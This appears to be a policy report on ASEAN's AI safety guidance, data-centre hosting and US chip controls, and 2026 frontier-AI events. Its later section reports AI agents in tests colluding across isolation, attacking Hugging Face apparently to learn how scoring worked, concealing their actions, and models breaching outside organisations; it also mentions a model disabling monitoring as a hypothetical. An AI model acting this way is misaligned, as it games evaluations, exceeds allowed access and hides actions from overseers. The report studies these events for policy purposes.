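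For loss of control and misalignment, the 2025 guide proposes only more research. ASEAN would bring researchers together to share their work and identify priorities for the region. The guide also suggests that member states' AI safety institutes, where they exist, talk to each other and connect the region to international discussions. This could build the expertise the region would need for more ambitious measures. But the chapter provides no funding, names no specific research questions, and doesn't require anyone to act on the findings.

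### What three of the recommendations could become

ASEAN proposes a common understanding of what an AI incident is and how organisations should track, document and report one (3.4). It suggests that the need to report should depend on severity, and it lists regulators among the possible recipients but does not specify who should receive the reports.

The definition is also too narrow for frontier risk. ASEAN counts a failure as an "incident" only if it causes sufficiently severe harm. If a model tries to disable its monitoring during a test and fails, nobody is harmed, but a government would still want to know, because a warning is useful only before a catastrophe. ASEAN does mention vulnerability reporting, which can happen before any harm. It could extend that idea to near misses and name a body to receive the reports, which would earn a "yes" on the fifth of the six questions. Many reports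 would have to come from users and victims, since the developers of frontier models are abroad. For example, a telecoms company can report an unusual attack without access to the model behind it.

The chapter on testing (3.5) is largely about the region's languages and cultures. ASEAN wants benchmarks, or standard tests, that reflect them, and an agreed list of evaluation tools so that companies can compare results across the region. The benchmarks should cover safety as well as fairness and performance, but the chapter does not mention dangerous capabilities.

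The regional focus could still be useful. A regional tester could ask a model in Khmer or Javanese for help making a nerve agent and check whether it refuses as firmly as it does in English. A developer in California may not have anyone who can write questions in those languages or judge the answers.

Testing what a model can do without its safeguards would be harder. ASEAN acknowledges that reliable methods for third-party testing are still in development and that the region needs enough independent testers. According to the interim report, developers often do not give outside auditors the access they need for a rigorous assessment. A regional tester with access only to the public version of a model could not evaluate it before release. ASEAN could ask developers for earlier access or, more modestly, for the results of tests they have already run.

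In the chapter on accountability (3.1), ASEAN proposes forums where developers, cloud providers, regulators and others work out who is responsible for what. These forums could produce a voluntary framework, which should align with international practice "where relevant and useful". ASEAN gives the example of the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organisations Developing Advanced AI Systems, which the Group of Seven issued in 2023.

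The code is meant for companies that ASEAN's own guides barely address, but the guide mentions it only in passing and sets no expectations for those companies. ASEAN could ask every frontier developer that sells in the region to state whether it follows the code and to share its evidence with member states. Governments could require this of developers whose AI they buy. The forums could also discuss frontier risk without any change to the guide, since ASEAN wants them to cover "new risks".

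### The Responsible AI Roadmap

Digital ministers approved another document, the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, in January 2025, according to ASEAN's Secretary-General in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit* (Kao, 2025). The Roadmap, which the American aid agency USAID paid for, lists steps for governments to take by 2030 (ASEAN, 2025). It has 38 action areas: 15 for ASEAN as a region and 23 for member states, in three groups based on how ready each country is for AI.

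Frontier risk, weapons and loss of control do not appear in any of the 38 titles or in the Roadmap's eight priorities, which include public-sector skills, start-ups, data sharing, and infrastructure such as data centres. The closest action areas for member states are in the group for the most advanced countries, which would adapt their governance frameworks as AI changes (A1.1) and strengthen their cybersecurity to reduce AI risks (A3.1).

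At the regional level, ASEAN would continuously review the Roadmap itself (C3.3) to keep it in line with the 2024 guide, which does not cover frontier risk, and with a planned agreement on the digital economy. The Roadmap seems to predate the 2025 guide, because it describes ASEAN's guidelines on generative AI as "upcoming". A review with those aims would not lead anyone to the discussion of frontier risk on page 17 of the 2025 guide.

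The Roadmap also says that such work stalls because efforts to make AI responsible tend to get lower priority than projects that attract venture capital, and because national AI agencies often have unclear mandates. Officials in that position seem unlikely to return to a distant risk unless someone tells them to.

### The six questions, one year on

The 2025 guide improves on its predecessor's six "no" answers in two places.

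| Question | Answer | Closest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the hazards? | Yes | Page 17 |
| Does it say which models it covers, by capability or compute? | No | "Highly advanced Gen AI systems", with no measure of either |
| Does it ask for pre-deployment evaluation? | Partly | Red teaming for unsafe behaviour before a system goes into use |
| Does it tie thresholds to actions? | No | More safeguards for riskier applications |
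| Does it send incident reports to a body that can act? | No | A common understanding of incidents |
| Does it give a body the means to check developers' claims? | No | Third-party testing, and dialogue between AI safety institutes |

The "partly" is generous because ASEAN does not mention testing how much a model could help someone build a weapon. It does describe red teaming as a way to expose unsafe behaviour and find out whether a system is safe enough to use, which goes further than checking for accuracy or bias. It also recommends regional guidelines on safety practices, which could include red teaming. In practice, though, the tests might cover only a company's chatbot and not the frontier model inside it.

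### Preparation or postponement

There is a good case for the page as it stands. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. ASEAN took a small first step by bringing weapons, loss of control and misalignment to the attention of officials from all ten member governments. Scams and deepfakes were already hurting people, so it was reasonable to spend more pages on them.

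A capability threshold would also have been hard to write in January 2025, and harder to enforce against companies abroad. Even a year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described how hard it is to decide when the likelihood that a model will undermine control is high enough to justify mandatory safeguards.

On a less favourable reading, ASEAN used "future consideration" to put the subject aside. It called for continued study but did not assign anyone to do it, set a date for a review, or specify what finding would justify moving a hazard from page 17 into the recommendations.

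The European Union responded differently to the same scientific uncertainty. Its Code of Practice, published six months after ASEAN's guide, required signatories to assess loss of control without waiting for better evidence. More than a year later, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still described the evidence on the relevant abilities as scattered and unevenly evaluated.

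The view that ASEAN's response was proportionate to the evidence is convincing for loss of control, because ASEAN fairly summarised the science, which gave little reason for urgency. It is less convincing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where developers were already seeing results in their own tests. It also does not excuse the lack of a review, since keeping the response proportionate requires tracking the evidence as it changes.

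ASEAN could have asked the working group to review page 17 every year, or whenever a leading developer raised its risk rating for a model, without setting a capability threshold. One developer had just done so for biological risk, and OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra in September 2026 would have prompted another review. ASEAN had an example of regular updating in its own guide, which describes the advice on securing AI systems from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The agency keeps that advice "live" and updates it as threats change.

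## Data centres and chips: what hosting gives the region, 2023 to 2026

Some frontier developers rent computers in Southeast Asia, where governments approve data centres, allocate land and electricity to them, and can inspect them. In principle, these powers let governments require developers to do things that voluntary guidance can only recommend. ASEAN's guides, however, treat frontier developers as distant companies that the region can only ask for information.

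### Capacity, owners and tenants

The industry measures data centres by the electricity their computers can draw, in megawatts (MW). Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had 1,110 MW in operation in the first half of 2026, another 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. The figures are from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reported by Yaacob in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (2026). Johor has almost caught up with Singapore, which has 1,118 MW according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

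Johor's data-centre growth began with investment diverted from Singapore, which stopped approving large new data centres between 2019 and 2022, according to AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026). (AMRO monitors the economies of ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea.) Singapore still limits new capacity. Its latest round of applications, which closed in March 2026, offered only 200 MW and set strict efficiency standards, according to The Nation's *ASEAN races to attract data-centre investment as spending nears US$30bn*.

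Other places nearby have room for data centres. W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* reports a pipeline of more than 460 MW, apparently for Indonesia's Riau Islands, the province that includes Batam. TechRepublic reports that 23.3% of data centre space is vacant in Bangkok, compared with 0.7% in Johor.

Published totals vary widely, mostly because they count different things. DC Byte's *Johor* gives 6,521 MW for the state, including early-stage projects. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at 23,500 MW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). But only 55 of the 117 are operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). AMRO expects Malaysia to have 3,000 to 4,000 MW by 2029, which is a better guide to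 what developers will build.

The investment bank Natixis estimates that 84% of ASEAN's data centres are used for co-location, in which tenants install their own servers in a hall that another company owns, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). The data centres' owners include American private equity firms, regional conglomerates and companies with links to China. One of the largest operators, Bridge Data Centres, belongs to the American investor Bain Capital.

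The tenants are harder to identify. Natixis attributes 32% of the operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China-linked owners or tenants. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand and about 15% in Singapore. If every unknown tenant were China-linked, the four-country share would be 63%. American cloud companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are the other large group of customers.

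The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented computers abroad would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026, and that three quarters of the data centres involved were in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Natixis, citing the same institute, gives 23% and two thirds. By either estimate, Southeast Asia would supply roughly a sixth of China's computing power. The institute warns that this is difficult to measure because cloud providers and data centre developers rarely disclose their customers or how much each one uses.

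That secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much of the region's capacity trains models and how much runs them. The same chips can do both, and outsiders cannot see when a tenant switches from one to the other. The evidence on training therefore comes from reports about particular companies.

### Models trained in the region

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had taken hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres, where they used American chips to train models. The engineers could not legally have bought such chips for use in China. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the case as evidence of a gap in the region's rules.

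The Financial Times later reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had moved some training of their Qwen and Doubao models to rented data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia (Jacobs, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*). The newspaper's sources said the shift had been steady since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. By May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought that such companies "seem to have primarily relied" on chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

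ByteDance also planned a much larger cluster in Malaysia with a regional company, Aolani Cloud. The cluster would use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal. ByteDance wanted the chips for research and to serve customers outside China, where it earns about a quarter of its revenue. Aolani had been leasing ByteDance older H100 chips in Malaysia since February 2025.

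These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources and do not establish how much computation went into training any one model. But they are consistent with each other and with Natixis's estimate of the size of the Chinese tenancy. It is reasonable to conclude that companies have trained large models in the region, but not that anyone has carried out a training run of a particular size there.

Other reports concern smuggling. The Decoder also describes a claim that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on thousands of chips smuggled into China from Southeast Asian data centres. For American export officials, renting and smuggling have the same result. The difference matters to a host government, which can inspect a rented cluster in Johor but not chips that have left the country.

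### The size of a training run

A simple calculation shows which of the region's sites could train a very large model. Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days on Nvidia H100 chips. A run of that size uses ten times the compute at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

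- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must perform about 1.16×10^19 operations a second.
- Dividing by 4×10^14 gives about 29,000 chips.
- At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they draw roughly 40 MW.

The H100 itself is rated at 700 watts. The rest of each server and the network between servers account for the other half, and cooling the building takes more electricity. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* supports the figure with data from the campus of that name in Johor, which had an estimated 34,000 H100-equivalents on 50 MW at the end of 2024. At that ratio, the run would need 43 MW.

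So a 10^26 run would occupy less than 4% of the capacity operating in Johor. The table shows how long the run would take on three clusters, if the whole cluster were devoted to it and ran at the efficiency used in the calculation.

| Cluster | Size in H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, end of 2024 | 34,000 | 85 days | 9 days |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia | 82,000 | 35 days | 4 days |
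| DayOne Nusajaya, October 2026 | 584,000 | 5 days | 12 hours |

The size given for the ByteDance cluster is based on a B200 doing 2.3 times the work of an H100, which is in line with the manufacturer's performance claims. Epoch AI based its estimates for Nusajaya on satellite images, company statements and assumptions about which chips are inside. It does not know who owns the chips. Even if the estimate for October 2026 is several times too high, the campus is large enough for the run.

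The power figure is too high for newer chips. Nusajaya now averages about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the same run would need only about 23 MW there. A government that set its reporting threshold at 40 MW would miss that run. Counting operations, or chips multiplied by the time a customer rents them, would work better.

A developer can also split a training run between sites. Five 8 MW halls, some in Johor and some in Batam, could share the work if the connections between them were fast enough, and none would look unusual to its host government. The calculation also excludes the experiments before the main run and the reinforcement learning that often follows it.

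The largest omission is the use of finished models. A criminal could use a stolen or open-weight model to find software flaws with a tiny fraction of 29,000 chips, because the model is already trained. A government could learn from reports of large training runs that a dangerous model might soon exist, but those reports would not help it notice a small group misusing one.

### Who controls the chips

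Nvidia designs the chips that these data centres depend on, and American law restricts their export. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a regulation known as the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and capped the total for many countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Buyers in eighteen allies and partners, none of them in ASEAN, were exempt from the licence requirement.

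The diffusion rule also restricted exports of the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, initially those trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. An American developer would have needed a licence to move such a model to a data centre in Johor. This was the closest American export law came to regulating frontier models themselves in the region. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

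The United States then turned its attention to chip smuggling. By July it had drafted restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. That same month, Malaysia began requiring a permit to move high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country, as The Decoder reported in *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

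The Malaysian permit covers the movement of chips, not their use. In November 2026, reporters asked Johari about Speedmatrix, a local company suspected of channelling chips to Chinese users. He replied that he could not see what law would justify an investigation if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

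American law left a similar gap. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they operated, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). But a Chinese company could apparently still rent time on someone else's chips. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to regulate such rentals, but it was still pending in the Senate in November, as the Khaleej Times reported in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

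BIS closed most of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

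BIS set the amount low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 758 H100s, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On the assumptions used above, a cluster of that size would need ten years for a 10^26 run, and in 100 days would do about a quarter of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption. Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the rule, because BIS combines the totals of data centres that share work.

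The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters do not need one if the exporter files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). For other buyers, BIS considers how effective the host country's export controls are and how well that country cooperates on enforcement.

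This control is much stronger than anything ASEAN has proposed, but it has a different purpose and depends mainly on the customer's nationality. An American company could train a model in Johor that met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and these licensing conditions would not require it to test the model or tell Malaysia what the model could do. BIS removed the old control on model weights at the same time, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, but it does not otherwise distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones.

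### What a host could require

If a foreign developer wanted to rent 40 MW in Johor for 100 days, Malaysia would first need to know that the developer exists, and at present it might not. Johari told Parliament on 1 December 2026 that he had asked the United States for a list of chip buyers because "we do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

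The building's owner may not know either, because it rents space to a cloud company, which rents servers to the developer, which may be working for somebody else. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) cites Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, who pointed out that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements. An effective rule would therefore have to apply to every company in the chain. The owner would name the cloud company, the cloud company would name the developer, and each would disclose who ultimately controls it. Tan recommends a confidential channel for such reports, which would meet some of the commercial objections.

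The new American rule already pushes the industry in this direction. A chip seller must get information about how a data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre refuses, the seller must assume the worst until it has resolved the doubt. Malaysia could ask for copies of the same records at little extra cost.

Malaysia is also planning a law that would require operators to report how many AI chips they import, how much power they use, where their sites are and who their largest customers are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Separately, the digital ministry expects to put a bill on data centres before Parliament in 2027. Johari has said that the disclosure requirement will apply only to chips under American export controls, so operators would not have to report a cluster of other chips, however large. That limit makes sense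 for a law that helps to enforce American rules, but a government worried about the models themselves would want to know about large clusters regardless of who made the chips.

Once Malaysia knew who the customer was, it could ask the developer to report, before a training run, how much computation it planned to use, who would hold the finished weights, and which tests for dangerous capabilities it would carry out. The cloud company could check the amount of computation, because it knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. Neither the cloud company nor the developer could easily prove the other two answers. This would be a new requirement, since the planned disclosures listed above do not cover training runs.

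Electricity records can't give an accurate count of a site's chips, according to Tom's Hardware, because chips often use less than their rated power and the consumption of the other equipment varies. A government could notice if a data centre that had imported thousands of chips used hardly any power, but it would need to inspect the site to find out what was inside.

The next step is to make these reports a condition of something the operator needs. Malaysia and its states already set such conditions for other purposes. Projects that the national Data Centre Task Force approves must have at least 30% local content, and a government agency monitors compliance through reports every six months, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). New projects in Johor must show where their electricity will come from, and the state has banned two categories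 of data centre that use extreme amounts of water, the Khaleej Times reported in *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

The same paperwork could require operators to identify customers and report large training runs. This requirement would be easiest to impose before construction, when the operator still needs approval. Of Malaysia's 117 approved projects, 62 were not yet operating in November 2026, and the operators of many of those will still want power connections or later extensions.

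Finally, the government would need to be able to inspect a site and stop a customer from using it. Cutting off the electricity to a shared building would shut out every other tenant, so ordering the operator to end one tenant's access is more precise. Malaysia has given an instruction of this kind. After the United States blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry had a government agency tell data centre operators not to host or serve them. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China.

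A data centre operator can also remove a tenant on its own initiative. Bridge Data Centres had earlier replaced Megaspeed as the tenant of 68.4 MW in Malaysia, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*, which cites Bloomberg. Bloomberg's sources connected the decision to an American investigation. Malaysia had not ordered the removal, although by the calculation above, the space was more than large enough for a 10^26 run.

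Suspending a developer's access to a data centre can delay a training run but may not end it. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so one that lost access in Johor could resume training elsewhere from its last saved copy. The host government would gain time and could warn other governments, but it could not eliminate the model.

### How strong the host's position is

The Megaspeed case supports one of the main objections to this approach, that the real power lies abroad. Washington made the decision and Malaysia passed it on. Johari told reporters in November that anyone who wants American chips has to "comply with the US rules and regulations", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. In 2024, Washington also made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, to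 keep its access to Nvidia chips.

But a data centre in Johor is subject to Malaysian law whoever owns it, and American rules can apply at the same time. Bridge's data centres must meet Johor's conditions on electricity even though Bain Capital owns the company. A Malaysian reporting rule would conflict with American law only if it required something American law forbids, such as disclosing controlled technical data. Malaysia could also offer Washington good records of who uses which chips, and might get more export licences approved in return, because BIS considers a country's enforcement when it decides on licences.

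A different objection is that the region hosts little of the training that matters. The economist Danny Quah told Fortune (2026) that only China and the United States can produce frontier models, and that Southeast Asians are "consumers, not competitors". He is largely right about who develops the models, but developers may train them elsewhere. If Carnegie is correct, Malaysia and Singapore have hosted much of the training of two leading Chinese companies' best models. The evidence does not show them playing a similar role for OpenAI or other American developers. The leverage that host countries have over training therefore applies mostly to Chinese companies.

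It may also be shrinking. The November rule makes it harder for those companies to rent, and analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift towards American customers. If the new tenants mainly run models for users in Asia, reports of training runs will be rare, and hosting will give governments less say over how developers build models. Governments would have to rely more on other leverage, such as testing models themselves or setting terms for market access. Checks on customers would still have some value, because they would make it harder for a criminal group, or an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, to rent a large number of chips anonymously.

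The objection that worries governments most is that operators will leave. Johor's industry grew because companies could not build in Singapore, and its neighbours are competing for the next ones. Thailand offers AI companies up to eight years of tax exemptions and Indonesia up to twenty, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Regional cooperation crucial as Southeast Asia’s AI boom accelerates*. The same article cites the Hinrich Foundation, a trade policy organisation, as saying that competing concessions weaken each government's bargaining position.

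Singapore's experience is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the country stopped approving new large sites altogether, and a company that cannot build has to go elsewhere. A form about customers and training runs would add little to the $17.9 billion cost that Epoch AI estimates for Nusajaya. Owners of existing campuses would probably fill it in, because the campuses cannot move and lenders want them full. Natixis cites an estimate that a cluster of B200s bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs.

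A rule in Malaysia alone would be least effective with the customers it most needed to reach, because some tenants would leave to avoid the form. A developer with nothing to hide might accept it as one more administrative task, but one that wanted to conceal a training run could rent in Bangkok or Jakarta, where about a fifth of data centre space is empty.

Joint rules would largely solve that problem within the region. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia could start without the other seven ASEAN members. They could agree on the size of run that customers must report, ask the same questions about ownership, and tell each other when they refuse a customer. They would also have to count linked sites in different countries together, or a developer could split a run between countries and stay below the reporting threshold in each. They could still compete for investment through their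 taxes, electricity prices and water rules.

The United States has already tested part of this idea on the four countries. Its November rule imposed the same licence requirement on all of them on the same day, so a buyer gains nothing under that requirement by moving from one to another. BIS can add further countries if the trade shifts. The four governments did not choose the rule, but it has shown that a common requirement is feasible, and they could use the customer records it produces for their own purposes.

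Joint rules would achieve much less beyond Southeast Asia. Natixis mentions deals in Japan and ByteDance data centres in Finland, and The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that Chinese companies can still rent computers inside the United States. Moving that far would take time and probably money, since Johor's attractions include cheap land and power, but a well-funded developer could do it.

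ASEAN could add common questions for customers to its January 2026 Guide for Sustainable Data Centre Development. If adoption were voluntary, however, a developer could avoid the questions by going to any state with spare capacity that had not adopted them.

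## The events of 2026 and whether an importing region has reason to act

A few governments can act on frontier risk because they host data centres, but whether they have reason to depends on what the models can do. ASEAN set that subject aside "for future consideration" in January 2025. From April 2026, a series of tests and accidents produced much better evidence. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, mixed for loss of control and weakest for biological weapons.

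### A model that its developer held back

On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of zero-day flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described some flaws that developers had already repaired, nearly all of which the model had found without human guidance.

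A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, for 16 years. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to fix as much as they could first.

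Announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is also good advertising, so independent tests matter. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published some results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

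AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation built around industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

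These attacks would be cheap. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. That many would cost $2,500 to $12,500 at the prices Anthropic listed for participants, depending on how many of them the model writes. With three successes in ten attempts, each successful attack would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000.

Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version in May. It finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six could be luck, given so few attempts. Completing the second simulation is a clearer sign of progress because no model had done it before.

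AISI has also revised its estimate of how fast models' cyber capabilities are growing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and had shortened it to 4.7 months by February. Capabilities would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by almost six at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether that was a lasting change or a single jump.

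However, the simulations were easier than real attacks because no defenders responded to the intrusion and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. A large bank in Singapore probably has a well-defended network, but many of the region's hospitals, local governments and small companies probably have small, weakly defended ones.

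### The breaches of July

In April, the main worry was what a criminal might do with such a model. By the end of July, it was clear that models could also attack outside companies without being asked.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that they also tried to hide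 what they had done.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. A configuration error had given the models internet access. In one case, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Human error played a larger part here than at OpenAI, because nobody had meant to leave the connection open.

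*Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*, in The Straits Times, reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database in June and that Australia's prime minister made the incident public in September. Australia, like the members of ASEAN, imports its frontier models.

ASEAN's guide cited a broad consensus that current technology could not cause a loss of control. The July incidents do not fully refute that view, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, and no evidence suggests that they could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down. But OpenAI did not know until about a week after the attack ended, so it could not intervene while the attack was under way. The agents also cooperated, left the test and concealed their actions. The guide had treated these behaviours as distant possibilities, if it mentioned them at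 all.

### How Southeast Asian governments responded

Singapore reacted first, when its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) issued an advisory on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement. The agency warned that frontier models could cut the time needed to find flaws and build attacks from months to hours, according to CNA's *Singapore urges firms to strengthen cybersecurity amid AI risks*. It told companies to fix flaws in systems connected to the internet, require more than a password to log in, and remove access rights that employees did not need. It said it had seen no sign yet of anyone misusing such capabilities.

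The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, told banks to "redouble efforts" on security (Malay Mail, *Singapore sounds alarm on AI cyber threat*, 2026). By early May, it had met the chief executives of major financial institutions (Oh, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, 2026). On 5 May, CSA wrote to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services. It urged them to review whether their risk assessments accounted for AI, whether they knew which systems and suppliers they depended on, and whether they could repair flaws fast enough. David Koh, who heads CSA, warned that the assumptions behind their existing controls "may no longer be valid".

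Two bank chief executives disagreed about how much Mythos had changed the threat. Tan Su Shan of DBS, Singapore's largest bank, said that the model "amplifies the risk" because attacks could come faster and in greater numbers, according to Ngui, Wee and Li (2026). She added that banks could use the same tools to defend themselves. Bill Winters of Standard Chartered called Mythos a "sensational representation" of a threat that had existed for years.

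Elsewhere in the region, the response was slower. SAPinsider, a trade publication for users of business software, surveyed governments' reactions across Asia. Malaysia's National AI Office was examining AI risks in finance, but the government had issued no directive on frontier AI and cybersecurity. Indonesia's parliament was considering a cybersecurity bill that would require human control over AI used in critical infrastructure. But Thailand's computer emergency team warned organisations within days of OpenAI rating Astra "Critical" in September.

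A week before Anthropic's announcement, Malaysia's central bank published a review that ranked cyber risk as financial institutions' top concern. The bank reported no major incidents or direct breaches at local institutions that began with their outside suppliers, according to Malay Mail's *BNM* (2026). Operational losses, mainly from a few cases of fraud and system disruption, had risen but came to only 0.11% of the banking system's capital. The review is a useful baseline because it describes the banks' position just before Mythos Preview became public.

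Singapore's response to the July incidents was less impressive. On 5 August, Lee Hui Ying, a member of parliament, asked how the government was assessing the risk after reports that OpenAI's models had carried out cyberattacks autonomously. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) referred her to an answer that Tan Kiat How, one of its ministers, had given on 5 May. Tan had said that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run an attack from start to finish, though it was "a matter of time". The defensive measures he listed were still sensible in August, but the Hugging Face attack was close enough to what he had predicted to warrant a new assessment.

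### Who could use the restricted model

Anthropic's launch partners were all American. According to Oh, Tan told Parliament in May that Singapore's government did not have access to Mythos Preview and knew of no local bank that did. MDDI said in the same answer that it did "not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model". It was working with partners who had access, to learn what they could tell it.

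Britain's banks were in a better position, because Anthropic said on 16 April that it planned to give them its Mythos model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that the company expanded its access programme, Project Glasswing, to about 200 organisations in June. The new members came from more than 15 countries, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* (2026). They included South Korea's internet security agency, which joined on 3 June, less than a month after the country's National Security Council held an emergency meeting about the model.

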